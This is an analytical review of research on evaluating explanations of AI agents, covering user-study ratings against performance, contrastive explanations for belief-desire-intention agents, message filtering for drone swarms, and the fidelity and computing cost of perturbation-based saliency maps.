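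Despite these preferences, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time taken, how often they accepted the agent's advice, or how much they said they trusted it. Across individuals, the questionnaire score correlated at 0.56 with reported trust and 0.43 with how socially competent the agent seemed, but only 0.15 with accuracy. Squaring these correlations gives shared variation of about 31%, 18% and 2%. Silva and colleagues take the correlation with trust as support for their questionnaire, but it would also appear if both scales partly measured how much people liked the agent.

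Another reason for caution is that the group without explanations averaged 158, well above neutral, on a questionnaire with statements such as "The explanations were useful." Some items concern the agent's reasoning in general, but a good part of any score evidently doesn't depend on the explanation. The researchers also wrote all the explanations by hand, so the results compare formats and provide little evidence about algorithms, whose counterfactuals may be less clear or less faithful.

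Silva and colleagues then proposed a shorter questionnaire. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers vary together, to cut the 30 items to 14. These cover transparency, usability and simulatability (whether the user could reproduce the agent's reasoning). The three groups had alphas of 0.81 to 0.83. The researchers left validating the shorter questionnaire to future work.

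### Individual preferences against the group average

The explanation format that does best on average may still be wrong for many users. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) had 17 people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction the car suggested a turn and justified it with a sentence, a saliency map or a decision tree. On average people ranked sentences first, saliency maps second and trees last, but 20% preferred trees to saliency maps. More than a quarter resisted wrong advice at least as well with another format as they did with sentences, and some people performed worst with the format they liked best.

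Twenty percent of 17 people is only three or four, so the result shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) is the fuller report and covers 30 people in the same kind of task. The average ranking was the same, and people who preferred a given format did not do noticeably better with it. People made the fewest consecutive mistakes with decision trees, although these were the least popular format and the slowest to read. They accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with saliency maps.

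In a second experiment with 60 people, the car chose a format for each user at each junction. It drew the format from a mixture of two probability distributions,

λ × (what this user likes) + (1 − λ) × (what this user performs well with),

where λ was high when a neural network predicted that the user would turn the right way anyway. Users accepted wrong advice more often when the car followed their preferences alone than when it used the mixture (p = 0.02). They gave the preference-only car more positive feedback during the drive, yet tended to judge afterwards that the mixture had suited them better. However, the mixture did no better than giving everyone sentences. Personalisation therefore beat following users' wishes or choosing at random, but there is no evidence that it beats a good standard format where one is known.

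Both car studies measured a narrow kind of understanding. The researchers marked wrong advice with a planted clue, such as a reference to the time of day, and told participants to look out for it. Someone could learn to spot these clues without understanding how the car chose its route.

### A survey of twelve people

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) presents an agent that schedules hospital nurses under 20 rules and takes a penalty for each one it breaks. If a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has a certain Saturday off, the program forbids that day off, searches for another schedule and reports which rules the new schedule would break. Twelve people read two such explanations, and nine of them (75%) said that the first made sense. The second also got nine yes answers. Those who said no mostly said they had to reread the explanation.

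Nine out of 12 is weak evidence about readers in general. Even if the 12 were a random sample of future users, the true share could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%, based on a 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples. There was also no second version of the explanation for comparison.

Merhout and Inclezan could have tested understanding by asking whether Zelda would still have that Saturday off if she had stated no preference, then checking the answers by running the scheduler. Asking their original question of a larger sample would not test understanding.

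Such a survey can miss an unsupported claim, as it did with the second explanation, which was about why a nurse called Howard was not given a certain day shift. The program stopped its unfinished search for an alternative schedule after five seconds and used the best one found so far. The explanation still stated that all possible schedules would break a rule, which an unfinished search can't establish. A note mentioned that other schedules might break different rules, but not that one might break none. None of the 12 readers said that the explanation didn't make sense, and they had no way to detect the problem.

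### When people prefer the less helpful explanation

People can prefer one explanation but perform better with another. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, recommended an answer and justified it with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. The task involved a series of separate judgements rather than an agent's course of action, but the choice between two explanations is the same.

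Of the 65 people who saw both types of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists to the example meals and 65% trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with the example meals and 48% with the lists. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

Preferences also changed with the task. When 183 other people had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, 62% preferred the example meals, and accuracy was 64% with both types of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that mental effort explains the reversal, because people who must predict the AI's answer have to study the explanation and so favour the easier one, while people making their own decision can skip it and follow the recommendation. The result counts against relying on prediction tests alone, as well as against ratings, because the prediction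 test found no difference between two explanations that affected people's decisions differently.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, found a similar conflict with agents that drive on a simulated highway. The explanations were a video of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action, a bar chart of the rewards it expected, and a combination of the two. Participants judged which of two rewards each agent gave more weight to, such as high speed or changing lanes. In a between-subjects experiment with 115 people, accuracy was 64% with the combination, 45% with the charts, 42% with the videos and 31% with only a summary of the agent's driving. A within-subjects experiment with 49 people gave almost the same figures for the three explanations, but 53% of them ranked the combination last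 and 57% ranked the videos first.

The combination always came last in the within-subjects experiment, so participants may have rated it lower because they were tired. The order can't explain its higher accuracy, because the same advantage appeared in the between-subjects experiment. Satisfaction ratings did not reflect that advantage either. They were measured on an adapted version of the Hoffman scale with an alpha above 0.9, and did not differ significantly between groups. In the first experiment, the group that received no explanation had the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, and the lowest accuracy.

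Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants had to identify what had gone wrong for an agent after its surroundings changed. Those given explanations succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those without, and were also more satisfied. But it is impossible to tell from ratings alone whether they agree with performance.

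### Reasons to keep collecting ratings

Buçinca and colleagues expect users to ignore explanations that demand too much effort, and they recommend ratings as a complement to performance measures. A participant in the highway study called the combination "too confusing". Outside an experiment, that person might well switch it off and lose the benefit. Amitai and colleagues suggest revealing the information in stages, which they would have had no reason to consider if they had measured only accuracy.

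Some goals are subjective. If a hospital wants nurses to accept a schedule as fair, their opinion of the explanation is part of the result. Readers are also the best authority on whether they wanted to know more. In the nurse-scheduling survey, five of the 12 people said that Howard's explanation gave too little information, which is useful to a designer even though the sample is tiny.

Ratings can also expose false confidence when researchers collect them alongside a test. Gyevnar and Towers argue that users' beliefs should match how well the explanation works, because people with strong but wrong beliefs about an agent may do worse than people with no explanation.

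### Trust that matches reliability

Explanations can raise trust in systems that don't deserve it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) distinguishes high trust from appropriate trust, and notes that an explanation can increase trust while making it less appropriate. Appropriate trust includes justified mistrust. According to *Measures for explainable AI*, users should know when to rely on a system, and may rightly trust it for one task and mistrust it for another.

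Users' trust has to rise when an AI's advice is right and fall when it is wrong, not just match the AI's average reliability. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. A user who accepts a random three-quarters of its answers and reverses the rest will be right in only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases, which is worse than always following the AI.

This can be measured in the meal experiment because each question had two possible answers. A wrong answer after wrong advice therefore means that the person accepted the advice.

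| | Example meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 78% | 81% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 37% | 52% |
| Difference | 41 points | 29 points |
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People trusted the AI more when they saw the lists, but they were better at telling good advice from bad when they saw the example meals. If these acceptance rates stayed the same, people would get more answers right with the lists only if the AI was right more than about 83% of the time. Even that advantage depends on the three-point difference in the first row, which was not significant. Trusting the AI too little also leads to mistakes, since people who worked without it got only 46% of the answers right.

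To measure appropriate trust, a study has to include some of the agent's mistakes and count separately how often people accept good and bad advice. A trust questionnaire can't replace these counts. In the 2022 comparison by Silva and colleagues, trust ratings appeared unrelated to how often people accepted the agent's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

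## How long an explanation should be

In experiments on explanations of agents, readers have responded more to which reasons an explanation contained than to how many. These results only partly support the assumption, common among designers, that a shorter explanation is better. Length is a tempting proxy for the reader's effort because a program can count an explanation's words or reasons instantly, whereas tests and ratings need participants.

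### Belief-desire-intention agents and goal-plan trees

Much of the evidence comes from *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents. A BDI agent's beliefs are the information it has stored about its surroundings, and they may be out of date. Its desires are outcomes it could work towards, and its intentions are the ones it has committed to. A designer usually writes the agent's plans as a *goal-plan tree*, with a goal at the top, sub-goals below it and actions at the ends of the branches. For some goals, the agent must complete every branch beneath them, often in a fixed order. For others, it chooses one branch, and each branch may have a condition that must hold first.

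Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, use the example of an agent that fetches coffee:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do all, in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one): fetch your own, or fetch a colleague's
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office: go there, take a pod, get the coffee
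  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money: go there, pay, get the coffee

The kitchen coffee is free but poor, the office coffee is free and decent, and the shop coffee is good but expensive. Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there.

### From six reasons to two

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes how a program can explain such an action using desires, beliefs and *valuings*, which are preferences between options. To answer "why did you fetch your own card?", the program starts at that action and works up the tree:

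1. It collects the goals above the action, but skips those that only offer a choice, because the chosen branch is more informative. "Get coffee" and "get a staff card" drop out, which leaves the desire for kitchen coffee.
2. It collects the conditions that had to hold along the way. The agent had its own card, and a staff card was available.
3. At each choice, it notes which options were impossible. Ann was not in her office.
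4. At each choice, it also notes which options were possible but not taken, and records a preference. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

This gives six reasons. If the user adds the foil "instead of a colleague's", the program finds the lowest goal that both actions serve, "get a staff card", and discards the reasons from higher up the tree, since they apply equally to both cards.

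| Reason | Kept when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | No: either card would serve this goal |
| A staff card was available | No: this is a condition for kitchen coffee with either card |
| Ann was not in her office | No: this concerns where to get coffee |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No: this also concerns where to get coffee |
| I had my own card | Yes |
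| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | Yes |

How much shorter the explanation becomes depends on the foil. If the user asks "why did you fetch your own card instead of going to the shop?", the two actions share only the top goal, so all six reasons remain under Winikoff's rules.

Users often don't state the foil. The program then works out the answer for every valid foil and includes every reason that appears in at least one of those answers. For the card question, going to the shop is a valid foil, so the answer again has six reasons. This default avoids leaving out a reason the user might need, but it can also mean that the explanation is no shorter.

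These answers take little computing because the program needs only the tree and a record of what the agent did, with no training and no simulation of the foil. Fully checking that the foil could have happened would require exploring possible runs, so Winikoff instead used a simple test of the two actions' positions in the tree. The reasons come from the same tree that produced the behaviour, so fidelity is less of a problem than with a neural network, and the main question is which reasons to include.

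### Length savings in 1,000 random trees

A contrastive answer of this kind can never contain more reasons than the full one, because the filter only removes them. To measure how many it removes, Winikoff created 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, up to five levels and two to five branches below each goal. These settings resemble a 22-node tree from earlier research. For every action in every tree, a program generated a run in which the agent took that action, then counted the reasons in the full answer and in the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

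Once the full answer exceeded about ten reasons, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length as the full one grew. Full answers add reasons at each level of the tree, while contrastive answers stop where the action and the foil split. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full ones for two existing trees, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics program.

The simulation gave every valid foil equal weight, but users may be more interested in some than in others. If they mostly ask about big alternatives, such as the shop instead of the kitchen, their explanations will be shortened by less than the median suggests.

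### Readers' reactions to full and contrastive answers

Winikoff expected shorter answers to take less mental effort and therefore to be more popular and more effective. The survey that followed did not measure effort or reading time. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none.

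Of 161 responses, Winikoff excluded 30 for failed attention checks and another 27 because two measures of trust were inconsistent, leaving 104. The second exclusion could have introduced some bias, since trust was also an outcome. The group sizes inferred from the published averages are 35 with full explanations, 34 with contrastive ones and 35 with none.

At the end, everyone saw both explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred.

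| Action | Reasons in full answer | Contrastive answer | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | The ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes by hand | 3 | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | 4 | It has a spatula | Full |
| Drone moves towards a charging station | 4 | It was not at the station | Full |
| Drone hands supplies to a responder | 7 | It is there, holding supplies not yet delivered | Not significant |
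| Drone moves towards the depot | 7 | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | Split into two camps |

The first four preferences are statistically robust, but they don't follow length. People preferred one reason to five in the first scenario, but four reasons to one in the third and fourth. The groups given full and contrastive explanations also didn't differ significantly in whether they rated the level of detail as too little, about right or too much. However, with groups of this size, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

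People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, and 3.33 and 3.5 with no explanation. It was lowest with full explanations, though Winikoff gives the medians as 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone in one passage and swaps the two figures in another.

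Neither contrastive nor full explanations differed significantly from no explanation in their effect on trust, so there is no good evidence that contrastive explanations raise trust compared with giving none. Something other than length may also explain their advantage over full explanations. In both delivery scenarios, the full explanation included "I have a task to guide the first responder", although the drone's task was to deliver supplies. The contrastive explanations left out this puzzling reason.

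Participants also said whether they believed the system had done what it should. In the spatula and charging station scenarios, people given full explanations were less convinced of this than people given no explanation (p = 0.010 and 0.012). These were also the two scenarios in which participants preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. The evidence is not strong, because the correction for multiple tests appears to cover only the comparisons between groups, and neither result would remain significant after a further correction for the six scenarios.

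Winikoff suggests that explanations that are too long or complex may reduce confidence. Winikoff cites another experiment, by Kaptein and colleagues, in support, but it doesn't fit this account well. Children with diabetes followed a health app's suggestions less often when the app explained them, even though the explanations gave only a single reason. Kaptein and colleagues suspected that the app was telling children things they already knew. The same could be true of a robot that says, while making pancakes, that it wants to make pancakes.

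Both systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so higher trust was appropriate. The survey can't show whether either kind of explanation would help people notice a mistake. It also asked people how well they understood instead of testing them.

### Foils the user never had in mind

The spatula scenario shows how a filter can remove the reason a reader needs. The program's foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it. Either way of flipping makes sense only once the first side is ready, so the filter removed that reason because it couldn't explain the choice between them. The remaining explanation, "I did this because I have a spatula," didn't help anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment instead of waiting.

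Winikoff offers this as a plausible explanation for the preference in the spatula scenario, and it fits the charging station too. Participants had read that the drone had agreed to guide a responder and that its battery was low. They probably wondered why it was not guiding the responder, and the answer is the low battery. The contrastive explanation instead explained why the drone was moving towards the station and not already charging. A low battery is a reason both to move towards the station and to charge, so the filter removed it.

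None of the participants had asked a question. The program supplied the foils, and four of the six contrastive answers didn't mention their foils. The survey therefore tested answers to questions that the participants may not have had, and answers to their own questions might have done better.

Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves. This adds a few words to the question, but the program then doesn't have to guess the foil. The program still assumes that the action the user asks about is the first one that surprised them, so it omits the conditions for all earlier actions. A user who only notices a problem late in the run may therefore get an explanation that leaves out relevant earlier conditions.

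### When a short explanation says too little

An earlier survey found little support for keeping explanations as short as possible. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked 74 people to imagine that a phone assistant unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home, although they usually walk or cycle. Participants ranked five explanations, each using up to four elements: beliefs, including that no bicycle was available; a valuing, that the bus was faster than walking, which the assistant believed mattered most to the user; a desire, to let the user catch the bus; and a link, that catching the bus required a ticket.

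| Explanation | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | First |
| All four ingredients | Joint second |
| Valuing only | Joint second |
| Beliefs only | Joint last |
| Beliefs and desire | Joint last |

People rated the longest explanation and one that contained only the valuing as equally comprehensible. Adding the desire to the beliefs made an explanation longer without raising its rank, but adding the valuing moved it from last to first.

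Winikoff and Sidorenko concluded that the single-reason explanations used in earlier research are too short. Their results support adding beliefs to a valuing, or a valuing to beliefs, but they don't show that every single-reason explanation is inadequate, because the one with only a valuing did fairly well. The evidence also comes from one scenario, where a choice between ways of getting home surprised the user. That is exactly the kind of situation where a preference is informative.

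People were less likely to prefer an explanation that contained a link. But only the longest explanation had one, so Winikoff and Sidorenko could not tell whether people disliked the link or the length. They advised against dropping links until someone has tested the effect of links separately from length.

This survey's results also limit what the 2026 survey can show about full explanations. None of the 12 explanations for the pancake robot and the drone, full or contrastive, contained a valuing. The full ones were long but lacked the element that had made the most difference to readers three years earlier.

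### Filtering messages from many agents

The length of explanations is a bigger problem when one person supervises several agents that each send their own. In *Human-agent Explainability* (2020), Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues showed 27 students a simulation of drones delivering packages. Eleven saw no explanations, eight saw every message from the drones, and eight saw only messages above a set priority. The last part of the simulation had ten drones.

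Students who saw explanations rated their understanding higher than those who saw none. In the last part, those who saw every message agreed more strongly that there was too much detail (a median of 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 with filtering, p = 0.044). That question measured complaints about detail, not understanding, though Mualla and colleagues took the result as proof that filtering improves understanding when there are many details. The unfiltered group scored higher on the question closest to understanding, which asked whether watching the simulation once had been enough to understand it (4 against 3, p = 0.058). Both results are only weak evidence because each group had eight people.

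A larger experiment suggests that a simple filter can remove too much. In *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021) compared three versions with 30 people each. One used a fixed priority threshold, another used an adaptive filter that cut messages only when there were many, and the third combined the adaptive filter with contrastive explanations of unexpected events. Afterwards, participants estimated how many packages the drones had delivered and how many problems had occurred.

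| Version | Average estimate of packages (correct: 30) | Average estimate of problems (correct: 12) | Rating for "sufficient details" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter | 15.0 | 3.3 | 2.57 |
| Adaptive filter | 20.1 | 6.1 | 3.53 |
| Adaptive filter and contrastive explanations | 24.1 | 7.9 | 3.57 |

People with the fixed filter missed nearly three-quarters of the problems on average and rated the detail significantly less sufficient than the other two groups did. The version with contrastive explanations did significantly better than the fixed filter on all four questions about people's own understanding, but not significantly better than the adaptive filter alone. Contrastive explanations could make messages longer because they included what a drone had been expected to do as well as what it did.

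The two estimates are at least objective measures, though Mualla and colleagues report no significance tests for them. They measure whether people noticed events, not whether people understood the drones' reasons, and noticing depends partly on whether the filter let the messages through. No group saw every message, so the experiment can't show whether adaptive filtering is better than no filtering.

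### What length can measure

Even as a measure of reading, length depends on whether one counts reasons or words. For the charging station, the contrastive answer had a quarter as many reasons as the full one but about half as many words (16 against 31), partly because it had to name the foil. At four words a second, the short answer takes 4 seconds to read and the long one about 8. The difference hardly matters for one answer, but over 1,000 decisions it adds up to more than an hour. Word counts are therefore a reasonable estimate of how much time someone needs to read many explanations.

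A shorter explanation can take more mental effort to understand if it leaves the reader to work out a missing reason. Researchers can measure effort more directly with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, effort, frustration and similar burdens. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports its use with 213 people who worked with Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by trial. Participants reported less mental demand and effort with explanations than without, even though the explanations gave them more to take in. Overall load did not differ significantly between the three explanation formats. The task didn't involve an autonomous agent, but the result suggests that additional text doesn't necessarily mean additional effort.

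A designer can let the length of an explanation depend on a conversation with the user. Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* proposes a dialogue in which the user and the agent gradually reveal what they believe happened, until they find where their accounts differ. The user of the search-and-rescue drone could then say that it should be guiding the responder, and learn that its battery is low without reading the other three reasons. The user would spend less time reading but more time asking, so a fair comparison with a fixed explanation would have to time the whole exchange.

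## Saliency maps: faithfulness against seconds of computing

People can look over a saliency map in a moment, but computing one may take several seconds. Shortcuts that reduce this time can also make the map less faithful.

### Making a map by hiding parts of the image

A perturbation-based saliency map shows how much an agent's output changes when a program hides parts of its input. The simplest method is *occlusion*. Suppose an agent playing an Atari game has just chosen to go left. The program then does the following:

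1. It records q(I), the value the agent gives to going left in the current image I. This *q-value* is the agent's estimate of its return if it goes left now and follows its policy afterwards.
2. It paints a small patch of the image black and runs the agent on the altered image, I′.
3. It gives every pixel λ in the patch the score S(λ) = q(I) − q(I′).
4. It moves the patch and repeats until it has covered the whole image.

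A high score means the agent valued going left much less without that patch. Occlusion works with any agent because it needs only the agent's inputs and outputs.

However, hiding a patch can lower the value of every action at once. Occlusion then highlights the patch even though it had no influence on the choice between left and right. Puri and colleagues proposed SARFA in *Explain Your Move* (2019) to give more specific maps. SARFA converts the q-values to probabilities, which stay the same if all values fall equally. It then combines two numbers: Δp, the fall in the chosen action's probability, and K, which is near 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and falls towards 0 as that changes. The score is their harmonic mean:

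S = 2KΔp ÷ (K + Δp).

If hiding a patch lowers the probability of going left by 0.4 and barely disturbs the other actions (K = 0.9), the patch scores 0.55. If the probability falls by the same amount but K = 0.1, the patch scores only 0.16. In the Ms. Pacman goal test, people shown SARFA maps did no better than guessing.

RISE hides random parts of the image instead of one patch at a time. It runs the agent on N randomly masked copies and gives each pixel a high score if the agent's value tended to be high when that pixel was visible:

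S(λ) = (1 ÷ pN) × Σ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ).

Here Mᵢ is the i-th mask, I ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked image, and p is the probability that a mask leaves a pixel visible. LIME divides the image into segments of similar pixels and hides random combinations of them. It then fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output from which segments are visible, and uses that model's weights as the segments' scores.

### Counting runs of the agent

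Atari agents commonly take images of 84 by 84 pixels as input, so occlusion with one-pixel patches needs 84 × 84 = 7,056 runs of the agent. Patches of 2 by 2 pixels need 42 × 42 = 1,764 runs, a quarter as many, but the four pixels in each patch then share one score. With RISE and LIME, the user sets the number of runs directly, often between 1,000 and 3,000.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021, revised 2022) reports times that fit this arithmetic. Occlusion took 10.94 seconds per map with one-pixel patches and 2.80 seconds with two-pixel patches, or about 1.6 milliseconds per run either way. RISE took 5.09 seconds with 3,000 masks, or 1.7 milliseconds per run. Noise Sensitivity, which blurs small circles instead of blacking them out, took 22.84 seconds at its finest setting, as blurring roughly doubled the time per run.

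An Atari game shows 60 frames a second, and these agents choose an action every four frames, so they make 900 decisions a minute. Explaining all the decisions in one minute of play would take 42 minutes with two-pixel patches and about 2 hours 44 minutes with one-pixel patches.

### The insertion curve

The insertion test checks whether the pixels that a map ranks highest affect the agent. It starts with a fully hidden image and reveals the pixels in the map's order of importance. Huber, Limmer and André revealed 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image. After each step, they ran the agent and recorded its output for the action it had originally chosen. A faithful map should make this output rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. The deletion test hides the most important pixels first, and a faithful map should make the output fall quickly.

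Both tests depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. For example, a model might take two pixels, a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, and output 3a + b. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 0.3, and setting b to zero lowers it by 0.9, so a faithful map should rank b first. But adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by an average of 1.5 when added to a and 0.5 when added to b, so the map should rank a first.

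Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. Occlusion and RISE are optimal on the deletion test when zeros replace the pixels, while maps of the model's sensitivity to each pixel are optimal with added noise. With a large image classifier, the deletion test ranked methods differently depending on the replacement. The insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the classifier's training images. A map can therefore score well if the pixels it ranks highest quickly make a blank image more like the training images.

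Huber, Limmer and André found a related problem with agents, which sometimes gave a higher value to a completely hidden screen than to the real one. When this happens, a rising curve is hard to interpret as evidence of fidelity.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes filling the gaps with realistic content from an image generator. Where this test disagreed with older ones, users mostly preferred the maps it scored higher. Their preference is evidence of plausibility more than of fidelity, and Picard and colleagues found that such filling doesn't resolve the problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that the result also depends on other choices, such as how large an area to hide at each step. Adding more kinds of test doesn't settle the matter either, since *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation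 Faithfulness* (2026) reports that different criteria rank the same pair of explanations differently.

### The randomised-network check

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing something more basic, whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The researcher makes a map of an image with the trained network, then replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and makes another. The researcher repeats this one layer at a time, working back towards the input, until nothing the network learned remains. If the maps stay similar throughout, they can't be explaining what the network learned.

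Two popular methods for image classifiers, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed this check. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained network.

Passing the check proves little, though a failure is informative. A program that scattered random dots over the image would pass, because its maps would change every time. *Playing the network backward* (2026) likewise warns that a map can be sensitive to the weights without being faithful.

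The verdict can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), RISE maps made before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.999, which suggests a clear failure, but a rank correlation of −0.076, which suggests a pass. Smooth maps can have a high cosine similarity even when they rank the pixels quite differently. The choice of images matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passes a modified check in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the answer.

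Huber, Limmer and André applied the check to perturbation-based maps of agents, using 1,000 positions from each of four games. Most methods passed, but Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the agent's choice. The method's formula adds up the changes for all actions, and it became much more sensitive when they made it measure only the chosen action.

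### What the three-second cap cost

Before the main comparison, Huber, Limmer and André tried 4,918 combinations of settings on 10 Pac-Man positions and scored each with the insertion test. For each method, they then chose the best-scoring combination that took no more than about three seconds per map. The table compares these choices with the best settings when time was not limited. The last three rows show LIME with different programs for dividing up the image.

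| Method | Best score, any time | Seconds per map | Best score under the cap | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 7.03 | 12.05 | 1.46 | 3.00 |
| Occlusion | 6.76 | 10.94 | 2.33 | 2.80 |
| RISE | 3.21 | 5.09 | 2.66 | 1.54 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 3.08 | 5.79 | 0.94 | 2.62 |
| LIME (Quickshift) | 6.24 | 11.38 | 4.23 | 2.75 |
| LIME (Felzenszwalb) | 4.35 | 10.73 | 2.55 | 1.71 |
| LIME (SLIC) | 3.99 | 3.13 | 3.86 | 2.08 |

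The score is the sum of two standardised results, each showing how far a setting is above or below average. A fall from 6.76 to 2.33 is therefore a large drop in the ranking of settings, but it doesn't mean the map lost two-thirds of its fidelity.

Occlusion and SARFA saved about 75% of their computing time but lost 4.4 and 5.6 points, while RISE saved 70% and lost only 0.6. One likely reason is that using fewer masks only makes RISE's averages noisier, whereas using wider patches prevents occlusion from separating neighbouring pixels. The insertion test may also exaggerate the difference, since it rewards a precise pixel order that a person looking at the map might not notice.

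Longer computation did not always produce a higher score. The 22.84-second version of Noise Sensitivity scored 2.21, lower than the 5.79-second version. One-pixel occlusion took as long with grey patches as with black ones, but scored only 3.44 with grey.

The researchers set the cap to keep the methods comparable and finish their experiments in a reasonable time. For the randomisation check alone, each method had to make six maps for each of 4,000 positions, one with the trained network and one after randomising each of its five layers. The check takes 19 hours at 2.80 seconds per map and three days at 10.94 seconds. These constraints don't apply to someone investigating a single bad decision.

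The researchers used an Nvidia GTX TITAN X, an old graphics card, and a current one would produce the same maps faster. One-pixel patches should still take about four times as long as two-pixel patches, because they need four times as many runs. Time ratios between different methods are less stable, since a faster card may speed up the agent without speeding up the blurring or the division into segments.

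Published times may also measure different things. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) processes maps in the largest batches that fit in memory, and notes that its average times reflect throughput, not the delay for a single map.

### Why no method won on every measure

In the main comparison, Huber, Limmer and André used four versions of the insertion test, combining two ways of replacing hidden pixels (black or random values) with two measured outputs. The q-value largely reflects how good the whole situation is, while the *advantage* reflects how much better the chosen action is than the agent's other options. A map can be faithful to one and not the other. For example, the game's score display shows how well things are going but not whether the agent should turn left, and every method except SARFA regularly highlighted it.

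These are the average areas under the curve for Pac-Man, with higher numbers better:

| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, random | Advantage, black | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
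| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

A different method scores highest in each column. Occlusion does best for the q-value and SARFA for the advantage, but only when the map-making method and the test hide pixels in compatible ways. Black occlusion scores highest in the first column but below a random map in both columns with random values. With 1,000 positions per average, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, although only one agent was tested per game. The pattern doesn't hold for every game, since LIME did best on most measures in Breakout.

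A developer must therefore decide what the map should explain before choosing a method. The choice of what replaces hidden pixels is harder to justify, because nothing about the agent makes black more correct than grey.

### Later benchmarks and faster methods

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2024) compared perturbation-based methods with gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. Gradient-based methods need access to the network's internals but far fewer runs. On Breakout, DeepSHAP, a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, beat SARFA on all four fidelity measures. Masking the highest-ranked pixels left the agent's action unchanged 16% of the time with DeepSHAP's ranking and 25% with SARFA's. Masking the lowest-ranked pixels left it unchanged 63% of the time with DeepSHAP's ranking and 27% with SARFA's. DeepSHAP was also the fastest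 of the five methods, at 0.234 seconds per map on an ordinary processor.

The advantage was much smaller on Pong, where SARFA did better on one of the four measures. Xiong and colleagues also ranked pixels both by score and by absolute score, and kept the better result. This could help methods with negative scores but not SARFA, whose scores are all positive and so rank the same either way.

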